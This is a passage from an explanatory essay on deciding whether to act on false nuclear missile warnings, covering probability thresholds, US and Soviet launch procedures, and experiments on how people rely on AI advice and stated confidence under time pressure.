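During a missile warning, the next evidence after the satellite's report usually comes from radar, and the last is whether there are explosions. If the radar detects nothing by the time it should have detected missiles, that is evidence against an attack. On the crisis day, if a working radar that detects 99 percent of attacks had detected nothing, the probability of an attack would have fallen from 78 to about 4 percent. Officers who waited only for confirmation would miss this, the best reason to dismiss the alarm. But officers would also have to check that the radar was working, because an attacker might have disabled it.

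### Steps that can be undone

Leaders can also take precautions while they wait. Each precaution has its own F and M, and so its own threshold. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Step | If there is no attack | F to M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move leaders to a safe place | They come back | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send bombers into the air | They return to base | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Send submarines out of port | They return, but a rival may have reacted | 1 to 20 | 5% |
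| Launch missiles | Nobody can recall them | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In the quiet year, the satellite alarm alone implies a 0.1 percent chance of attack, which is about the threshold for moving the leaders. If an independent radar confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 9 percent, which is high enough for all the precautions but far too low for a launch.

A step that can be undone may still do harm. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how US bombers could take off on warning and return if the warning proved false. But after a series of accidents in the 1960s, the United States ended its practice of keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times.

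A rival may also mistake the precautions for preparations to attack. In a 1958 argument summarized by the National Academies, the economist Thomas Schelling said that if both sides see an advantage in striking first, each may fear that the other is about to do so, which makes an attack in a crisis more likely. An alert on one side could then cause an alert on the other, which the first side's officers might take as independent evidence of an attack even though their own alert caused it. Moving leaders quietly is safer in this respect than sending many submarines to sea at once.

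Unlike these precautions, calling the other side is most useful when there is no attack. The rival may be able to explain a research rocket or stop an unauthorized launch. In a real attack, the call wastes a little time and may reveal what the caller has detected. If a call does 100 units of good when the alarm is false and one unit of harm when it is real, it is worth making unless the probability of attack is above about 99 percent. A denial is weak evidence, but the other side could provide a launch notice or other details that officers can check.

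Calls require working lines and people ready to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russia remains committed to crisis communication and missile launch notifications with the United States, even though New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

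The United States has proposed similar arrangements among the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five have not agreed. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before it tested a submarine-launched missile in July. On November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could cover such notices.

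### Three procedures for a suspected attack

The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, according to Falcone and colleagues, because officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American land-based missiles and command centers. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence and about 25 for detection, assessment and the president's decision. In the 1980s, they extended the arrangement to submarine-launched missiles.

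The president alone has the authority to order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would confer with the defense secretary and military leaders and choose from prepared plans. Neither his advisers nor Congress can overrule him, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are in flight.

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes giving presidents an additional option called "decide under attack". Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, worries that a president who must either launch at once or do nothing may retaliate against a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. Based on the many exercises he has watched, he thinks presidents would probably be uncertain in the minutes they had to decide, but he gives no figures.

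Under Winnefeld's proposal, the president would order a strike by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles that would begin a few hours later. Bombers would take off right away. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike before it began. If the attack was real and killed the president, the strike would go ahead. A president who survived could also change the response as new information arrived. Winnefeld would keep the option of an immediate launch for when an attack is certain.

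Falcone and colleagues go further and would replace launch under attack with this procedure. The president would choose which forces to prepare and could, for instance, keep bombers on the ground to avoid alarming a rival. The delay would give staff time to compare readings from more sensors or wait for confirmation that weapons had landed. The sergeant in their 2028 story could then report the warning and keep checking it without fearing that a correction would come too late.

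The probability of attack needed to justify a delayed order depends on how reliably the president could cancel it. Suppose F is still 100, and M is 1 because the order ensures retaliation even if the president dies. If cancellation fails one time in 1,000, the expected loss from ordering a delayed strike on a false alarm is 0.1, and the threshold for giving the order falls from 99 to about 9 percent. If cancellation fails one time in ten, the threshold is still 91 percent.

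A low threshold makes the order easier to give, which is also a danger. If presidents gave the order after one false alarm a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cause a mistaken strike about once in a thousand years, which is as often as a real attack occurs in the running example.

Winnefeld considers this risk extremely remote. It would require a false warning and a presidential order, followed by the loss of either the whole command system in peacetime or the president with no successor available. But these failures might not be independent. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems and then disrupt communications to prevent a cancellation. They expect other means of communication to survive because no real warheads would have landed.

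In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. A preliminary command made this possible. The threshold for sending it was not very high, because the General Staff would still wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack. According to Podvig, the early-warning system classified an alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The General Staff then arranged a conference call that probably included the country's leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used portable terminals to transmit the preliminary command.

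An attack might kill the leaders during that wait. The preliminary command therefore also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leaders and the main command post. A system called Perimeter could send the order to individual silos using special missiles that transmitted it as they flew over the country. In the 1980s, officials discussed making the reserve post's response automatic and telling the adversary when they activated it. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

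The three procedures differ most in what happens when people can no longer communicate.

| | Launch under attack | Decide under attack | Soviet preliminary command |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders decide after a warning | Whether to launch immediately | Whether to order a delayed strike | Whether to make a launch order possible |
| What must happen before missiles fly | The president orders a launch | The delay ends without a cancellation | Staff confirm explosions and somebody orders a launch |
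| If the warning is false | Nobody can recall missiles already launched | The president has a few hours to cancel | No explosions follow, so no launch order should follow |
| If leaders are cut off after deciding | An order already sent still takes effect | The strike goes ahead | A reserve post may order a launch if its conditions hold |

Under "decide under attack", a loss of communications leads to a launch, while under the Soviet procedure it does so only if nuclear weapons have exploded, which makes the Soviet default safer after a false alarm. A US version could make the delayed strike depend on confirmed explosions, but it would then need detonation sensors, and links to them, that survive an attack.

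Waiting suited the Soviet Union partly because it had little to gain from launching quickly. According to Podvig, US missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet land-based force, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late for a considered decision. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began hardening its forces so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighboring silos. It could then retaliate during an attack, but it still planned to order a launch only after the first explosions.

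### US and Russian policy in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country can launch during a nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. The president's guidance also directs the department to reduce any pressure to launch during an attack. But land-based missiles remain on daily alert, so a president who considered using them would still face the short deadline.

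The 2024 report summarizes classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued that April (Mount and Kristensen, 2024, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*). The Trump administration has been preparing its own guidance. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a review begun in March 2026 would recommend more options for limited nuclear use and lead to updated guidance. In August, officials said that declaratory policy (what the government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons) would not change. That leaves open how the new guidance will treat launch under attack.

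Russia's doctrine already allowed nuclear use on reliable data of a ballistic missile launch. Since November 2024 it has also covered a "massive launch (take-off)" of other air and space weapons. This matters for false alarms because aircraft and cruise missiles are harder than ballistic missiles to confirm with two kinds of sensor. Podvig thinks Russia may intend the doctrine partly to make attackers uncertain, and that it would not necessarily prefer to launch on warning.

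The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes a US commitment from May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia stated the same year that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. However, governments have not agreed on how such principles should limit the use of AI. A human would arguably still be in the loop if an officer had two minutes to approve a machine's estimate of "95 percent" and no access to the data behind it.

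### The case for a prompt launch

Supporters of prompt launch argue that a country could lose its land-based missiles if it waits. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after the strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Winnefeld relies less on the silos and includes only "any surviving" land-based missiles in his delayed response. He would still keep land-based missiles as insurance against a technical failure in the submarines' missiles or warheads.

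If submarines can retaliate, losing the silos raises M but does not make it as large as F. M would be larger if a prompt launch could destroy enemy weapons before they were used, which strategists call damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that plans for this make nuclear war more likely, because Russia or China might launch sooner to avoid losing its weapons. The association campaigns for arms control, but its argument follows from the threshold, because anything that makes a rival's weapons more vulnerable raises the rival's M and lowers the probability at which it should launch. The Pentagon reportedly wants to emphasize damage limitation less.

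The risk of losing leaders is a stronger argument for acting quickly. Winnefeld expects that getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult if the president died before deciding. He and the designers of the Soviet system addressed this danger by letting leaders give a conditional order in advance. Protecting successors and communications better would also help, and it wouldn't add an order that somebody must remember to cancel.

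A third argument is that being able to launch promptly deters attacks. An article in War on the Rocks describes an official argument that keeping this ability preserves options and discourages a surprise first strike. The article argues against Nuño and Standley, two of the three researchers behind the critical likelihood ratio, who want the United States to train its nuclear crews to respond promptly to surprise launch orders. The Congressional Research Service reports a related view that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

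Deterrence matters when a government chooses its policy, but not on the day of an alarm, because by then a rival either has attacked or hasn't. Suppose a prompt-launch policy reduces the yearly chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, and a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started by an attacker. The policy is then worthwhile only if it adds fewer than one mistaken war per 10,000 years. If there is one serious false alarm a year, that means fewer than one in 10,000 false alarms can lead to a launch.

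Nobody knows how much prompt launch reduces the chance of attack, and the reduction may be close to zero for a country with submarines at sea. Even a delayed or uncertain response may be enough to deter an attacker. If an attacker would gain one unit from a successful attack and lose 100 from retaliation, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation should deter him. A delayed response that would go ahead without the president could deter him more than a prompt one that a surprised president might fail to order. Winnefeld therefore wants adversaries to know about his option.

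### Threats that it would do no good to carry out

In 1978, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a paradox in this kind of deterrence, which is that it may be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. A government may have good reason to threaten massive retaliation, since the threat may prevent a nuclear attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating could kill millions of people without saving anyone.

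Kavka also doubted that a rational and moral leader could form such an intention. In a later puzzle, he imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make the person ill for a day. The money is due in the morning whether or not the person drinks the toxin, so by the afternoon the person would have no reason to drink it. Someone who foresees this at midnight will find it hard to sincerely intend to drink it. A leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless would have the same difficulty intending to retaliate.

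Leaders could bluff about retaliating, but officers would still need plans and weapons to make the threat believable, and somebody might carry it out. Leaders could instead have a machine retaliate automatically, which would make the threat credible but remove the person who might recognize a false alarm. Or they could leave rivals uncertain about whether they would retaliate, which may be enough if even a small chance of retaliation deters those rivals.

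The paradox also affects the threshold. If retaliation would do no good, M is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so no warning short of certainty would justify retaliating. Those who set M above zero must say what retaliation would achieve, such as stopping further attacks or destroying forces that the enemy has held back. Some people may value punishment for its own sake, but they would have to weigh it against the deaths of civilians who took no part in the decision to attack.

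### Unlimited and disputed losses

Only the ratio of F to M affects the threshold, so leaders have to agree on that ratio but do not need to put an exact figure on the loss from a nuclear war. With F at 100, advisers who put M at 0.1 would require a probability of 99.9 percent, while those who put it at 50 would require 67 percent. They may disagree because they value foreign lives differently, expect different results from retaliation or worry about alliances. A range like this can still settle some cases, since none of these advisers should support a launch at 60 percent.

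The method fails if the losses have no limit. If F and M are both infinite, their ratio is undefined and so is the threshold. If only F is infinite, no probability below 100 percent would justify acting.

Records of past wars show how easily such infinities can arise. Deadlier wars are rarer, and researchers have often described this decline with a curve called a power law. Standley and colleagues cite one published estimate in which wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times as rare. Under that estimate, larger wars contribute more to the expected loss than smaller ones, without limit, so the average number of deaths is infinite. Standley and colleagues therefore chose a log-gamma curve, which falls faster at the upper end and gives a finite average.

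The log-gamma distribution fits the data very well, but it cannot show what happens in a nuclear war, because the largest loss by one state in the data is 7.5 million combat deaths. Deaths also cannot exceed the world's population, unless one counts future generations. An estimate of expected loss may therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the curve, or on whose deaths it includes, than on any evidence.

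The probabilities are disputed too. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes an argument between the researchers Pavel Podvig and Seth Baum during the war in Ukraine. Podvig said that nuclear strikes are too rare for a probability to mean anything, and Baum replied that this objection applies only to probabilities based on frequencies. If the figure is instead a degree of belief, two careful people may give very different figures, so a decision that depends on the exact number will be hard to defend.

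The US response to Russian threats in the fall of 2022 shows how leaders can act on such a probability. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025) describes how parts of the US administration saw a heightened risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In October, President Biden publicly compared the danger to the Cuban missile crisis. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that officials' estimate of the risk had risen at one stage from 5 percent to 50 percent.

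US officials said they saw no reason to change the readiness of their own nuclear forces. Instead, they warned Moscow of the consequences of using a nuclear weapon, and in November the director of the CIA delivered that warning in person to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. These steps made sense whether the probability of nuclear use was 5 percent or 50 percent, so the government did not have to decide which figure was right. It also had weeks to talk, because it was judging what Russia might do and no missiles were in flight.

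## How people use stated confidence when time is short

The thresholds in these examples assume that a leader gives a stated probability the weight it deserves, but in experiments people often don't. Some rely on a machine more than its record justifies, which is called automation bias, and others reject advice they would do better to take, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An officer could show automation bias by reporting an attack because the screen shows one, or by missing an attack because the screen shows none.

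Showing people a confidence figure does not by itself solve the problem. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict strangers' incomes with help from a program that was about as accurate as they were. The figures helped people recognize when to rely on the program but did not make their predictions more accurate, perhaps because the people knew little that the program did not. Later experiments added deadlines, badly calibrated figures and military tasks.

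### Advice under a deadline

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, just over half of them with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells, first without AI help and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

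The researchers measured reliance as the distance a person's estimate moved, divided by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the machine's figure. Ignoring the machine gives 0 and copying it gives 1. Mean reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

This measure counts every change in a person's estimate as reliance on the machine, including changes away from the machine's figure and the ordinary variation in anyone's estimates over two weeks. But a regression that took direction into account showed a similar rise, with the weight on the machine's estimate going from 0.41 to 0.48.

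In 7 percent of cases, a pathologist moved from the correct side of a medically important 25 percent threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. The countdown did not make this more common, but the average error in such cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. With only 19 cases in each group, that increase is uncertain. Overall, the advice still reduced the average error under the countdown, from 15.3 to 12.2 points.

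The pathologists ended up about halfway between their own estimate and the machine's. Averaging like this is a sensible way to estimate a share of cells, but a poor way to combine probabilities. In the quiet year of the running example, combining the officer's 0.1 percent with the program's 95 percent by Bayes' rule gave 1.9 percent. An officer who moved 48 percent of the way toward the program's figure would arrive at 46 percent, and one who moved 54 percent of the way under a deadline would arrive at 51 percent. The deadline would add five points to the officer's error, but most of the error would come from averaging.

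Averaging would also make officers agree more than their own judgements justify. Suppose two officers privately estimate the chance of attack at 20 and 40 percent, then both see "95 percent" on a screen and move 48 percent of the way towards it. They would report 56 and 66 percent, cutting the gap between them from 20 points to 10. A commander who heard both might take their agreement as confirmation, although much of it came from their seeing the same figure.

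### Advice before or after the person's own answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, everyone made an estimate before seeing the machine's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that order matters. In its second experiment, 316 people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, and an acceptable but inferior one and a wrong one 20 percent of the time each.

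Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others saw it only after answering, and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also saw timers, including one that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle. The table leaves out a group who saw the recommendation before answering, after answering or not at all, chosen at random for each puzzle.

| Arrangement | Timer | Same answer as the AI when its advice was poor | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
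|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | No | 41% | 0.77 | 76 |
| Advice first | Yes | 59% | 0.74 | 41 |
| Own answer first | No | 36% | 0.79 | 79 |
| Own answer first | Yes | 44% | 0.76 | 55 |
| No advice | No | – | 0.66 | 86 |
| No advice | Yes | – | 0.51 | 44 |

The timer clearly increased reliance on poor advice when people saw the advice before answering. The increase was smaller and less certain when they answered first. The reliance figures include mistakes people would have made without the AI, but those mistakes don't explain why the order made a difference.

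Under the timer, people who saw the AI's advice before answering scored nearly as well as those who answered first, and finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner. Copying the AI did little harm to their scores because its advice was usually good. A missile alarm in the quiet year is false about 999 times in 1,000, so an officer who trusted it in the same way would nearly always be wrong.

Anchoring is a likely explanation. People tend to start from the first figure or answer they have, which is the machine's unless they answer before seeing its advice. Adjusting away from that starting point takes effort, and a deadline makes them stop sooner.

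This would also explain an apparently contrary result that Swaroop and colleagues cite. Cao and co-authors always asked for the person's own answer first, and found that giving people less time to revise it usually reduced their reliance on the AI. Under a deadline, people seem to hold more firmly to whichever answer they already have in mind. The warning officer in the 2028 story sees the machine's report first, so he is in the riskier position.

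In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off for the same participants and found no clear increase in reliance on poor advice when it was on. But people who had worked against the timer kept working quickly after it was removed. Officers who train only on two-minute drills might also hurry through a decision they had hours to make, although twenty minutes of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

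People who accepted a lot of poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second. On hard puzzles under the timer, the more reliant half scored about 55 percent when the advice came first and 70 percent when they answered first. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an average can hide a group of people who are much easier to mislead.

### How people weigh a calibrated number

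None of those participants had to interpret a probability of being right. Nizri and colleagues used a statistical correction that made rain forecasts much better calibrated, then tested whether it changed how people acted on them. They gave 150 people 20 forecasts each from one of five versions of the system. The participants imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated how likely they were to cancel it. They then saw whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system.

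Another 175 people played bank loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the system's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then change their rating. They earned small bonuses for good decisions.

Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the probabilities in either task. The ratings followed the probabilities more closely when the researchers also corrected the probabilities for how people perceive them.

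The correction comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A stated probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 1 there would be none. The researchers used 0.71, a value estimated for Americans in an international survey, which gives the following weights.

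| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 95% |

The correction applies this formula in reverse. For people to give a 95 percent chance a weight of 95 percent, the screen has to show about 99 percent.

The distortion would also change the point at which a leader acts. Dividing the weight of an attack by the weight of a false alarm cancels the denominators and leaves the odds raised to the power γ:

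w(p) / w(1 − p) = (p / (1 − p))^γ

If the correct threshold for a launch is odds of 100 to 1, or about 99 percent, a leader who weighed probabilities this way would wait for odds of about 656 to 1, or 99.85 percent. The threshold for sending bombers into the air would fall from 1 percent to about 0.15 percent. If a curve estimated from a general survey applies to decisions about nuclear war, the distortion would make leaders slower to launch and quicker to take precautions.

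A closer match between numbers and actions does not mean the decisions were better. The correction also requires showing people a probability that the developers know is wrong. An officer who put the adjusted 99 percent into Bayes' rule in the quiet year would get a 9 percent chance of attack instead of 1.9 percent. The adjustment would mislead people who combine the number with other evidence, though it could help those who act on it directly.

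Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four versions that gave real forecasts, even though their actions did. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of reliance research, that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. A commander therefore cannot learn how officers will use a warning system by asking them whether they trust it.

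### Machines that overstate or understate their confidence

Users may not notice when a machine's confidence is badly calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and stated confidence and could change their own answer. The AI's accuracy was 70 percent throughout, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

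In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, the researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the right answers during practice. In both experiments, participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| Average stated confidence | Warning and feedback | Noticed the miscalibration | Wrong advice accepted | Gain in accuracy from advice |
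|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No | – | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 70% | Yes | – | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 8.0 points |

Without help, people noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three descriptions. Most thought its confidence was about right. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

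With the warning and feedback, about three quarters of people noticed that the AI was overconfident. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy did not improve significantly. They rated the AI's answers as less trustworthy, although the answers were as accurate as before. It would have been better to subtract about ten points from the stated confidence and otherwise use the answers as before.

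People benefited most from the well-calibrated AI. They scored about 65 percent on such photographs without help, so a gain of 12 points would bring them to about 77 percent, above the AI's 70. This result is more encouraging than the one from the income task. The benefit of a confidence figure probably depends on how often the person can correct the machine's mistakes.

Nizri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's accuracy by encouraging them to take its advice. Overstating confidence can help if people would otherwise neglect good advice, but it would be dangerous for missile alarms, which are nearly always false.

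A warning team could learn from ordinary missile launches that its software overstates its confidence, but it would have no experience of attacks to help it correct the stated probability of one. The second experiment combined a warning with feedback, so its results do not show whether the warning would have worked alone.

### The person's own confidence

People are less willing to accept advice when they are sure of their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

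The students' first answer differed from the AI's in 206 cases. Among these, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9 percent of the time when it was 5. The link between confidence and switching remained after the researchers allowed for whether each answer was correct, but it does not show that confidence caused the difference. Confidence is a useful guide only if it goes with being right, because a confident officer may resist a real alarm as well as a false one.

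The officer in the 2028 story can no longer see the raw sensor data, so he has little basis for his own opinion. If he behaved like the least confident students, he would usually accept the machine's conclusion. Another officer could be very confident that an event is not an attack simply because there has never been one. That is a reasonable prior in a quiet year, but he may be too slow to give it up in a crisis.

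### Explanations in fluent language

Cohen and colleagues showed the students the AI's answer and then an explanation. In half of the session, a language model wrote the explanations. In the other half, the explanations were images highlighting the parts of the puzzle that had affected the AI's answer. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

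The researchers then gave similar puzzles to 100 other students, with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probability for each option rejected its answer and found the right one 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for students who read a language model's explanation. The differences among the groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

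Explanations helped much more with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Among 80 students, those who read a language model's explanation scored 72.5 percent, against 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected 47.5 percent of the model's errors, against 27.5 percent for the answer-only group. The model's probabilities were less useful here because they were often very high for wrong answers.

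The difference is probably that readers can check a written argument about a written question more easily than a verbal account of a visual pattern, which they may accept because it sounds reasonable. A warning officer who reads "the exhaust signature matches a known missile" but cannot see the signature is closer to the students with the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues did not compare short explanations with long ones or clumsy ones with fluent ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of style from that of content.

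### Experiments with military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After practice, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. Parts of the aircraft were hidden, and the task became harder in the second half.

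After most judgements, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. This description acted as a general statement of confidence, and participants saw no percentages. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

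People changed their answer about 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, describing it as extensively tested raised this rate by only about two percentage points. The harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 points.

People's background in AI mattered more. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more. Switching can be right or wrong, so these estimates alone don't show which group used the advice best.

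Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. By their measure for this comparison, the cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time and the civilians 11.6 percent.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate for both. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

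Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they had better reason to keep their first answer. And the civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

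In both experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. People in the alien experiment resisted poor advice better when they answered first, so the low switching rates may not apply to an officer who sees the machine's conclusion first.

Another recent result suggests that people rely on machine advice too little. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when an attack could cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations from the AI reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its advice. If this is right, officers would be most skeptical of a machine when acting on its advice could kill many people. That skepticism would protect against a mistaken launch, but it could also delay a harmless precaution if officers did not distinguish between the two.

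### After repeated false alarms

People may also ignore good advice because a system has misled them before. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a failure increased distrust even of a normally very reliable system. Swaroop and colleagues made sure their AI's first two recommendations were correct, because earlier work had found that bad advice at the start could make people distrust a system. This evidence concerns mistaken advice in general, so it applies only indirectly to alarms.

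Errors can also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When a system is almost never wrong, people have little reason to check it. A few visible mistakes may therefore lead officers to check more carefully, but a great many may make them inattentive.

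There were 999 missile evaluation conferences from 1977 to 1983, or nearly three a week. An officer who concluded from them that alerts are usually false would have been right.

Officers who have learned to ignore alarms may keep ignoring them when the prior changes. On the crisis day in the running example, the chance of attack after an alarm was at least 27 percent, even if false alarms were ten times as common as usual. An officer who ignored the alarm would leave the estimate at 1 percent and might not move the leaders to a safe place. False alarms should reduce the weight an officer gives to the next alarm, but not to zero.

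### From experiments to real warnings

Most participants in this research were not experts. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Experience probably helps. Among the pathologists, reliance was about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15), roughly as much as the countdown added. But no warning officer has ever seen a nuclear attack, so they lack the direct experience that pathologists get from seeing tumors every week.

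*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when the stakes were higher, although they rated their trust in the AI about the same. If people respond to higher stakes by taking more time, a deadline removes that protection. An officer with two minutes to decide might then behave more like a hurried participant in an experiment than the gravity of the decision would suggest. He might also freeze, or reject the machine's estimate for fear of starting a war. An experiment using a puzzle with a three-dollar prize cannot show which of these he would do.

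*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment using a close replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. Even a good replica cannot make officers believe that missiles may be coming, but it can show what the officers look at, in what order and for how long.

The direction of these results is more likely to carry over than their size. Anchoring occurred among experienced pathologists as well as paid volunteers, and there is no obvious reason why high stakes would remove it. But an officer's reliance and the share of correct judgements overturned could differ from 0.54 and 7 percent, because both figures depend on how good the machine is, how many cases it gets wrong and how hard the task is.

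The experiments tested individuals using a machine, but a nuclear warning passes through several people. An officer who has seen "95 percent" might report "high confidence" to a general, who briefs the president. The president may not hear the machine's number, and could mistake the officer's words for an independent human judgement.

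## False missile warnings that officers rejected

Some officers have had to judge false reports of a nuclear attack in real life, unlike the volunteers in these experiments. The best-known cases date from 1960 to 1995, and none led to a launch. Declassified records suggest that popular accounts tend to overstate how certain the machines were and how close the world came to war.

### Thule, October 1960

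On October 5, 1960, a radar station at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD of a possible Soviet missile attack. The station was the first in the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and had begun operating days before. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent but gives no source. Other retellings also give this figure.

Two official histories describe the alarm without that figure. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray says it reached "alarm level five", the highest at the time. In *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues mention only a "potential missile threat". The closest number in Ray's study is the 99 percent "detection capability" that planners expected of the radars, which is different from the chance that an alarm is real. A later writer may have confused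 the two, or turned the top alarm level into a percentage. Unless a 1960 record containing the figure turns up, it is safer to say that the machine gave its highest alarm level.

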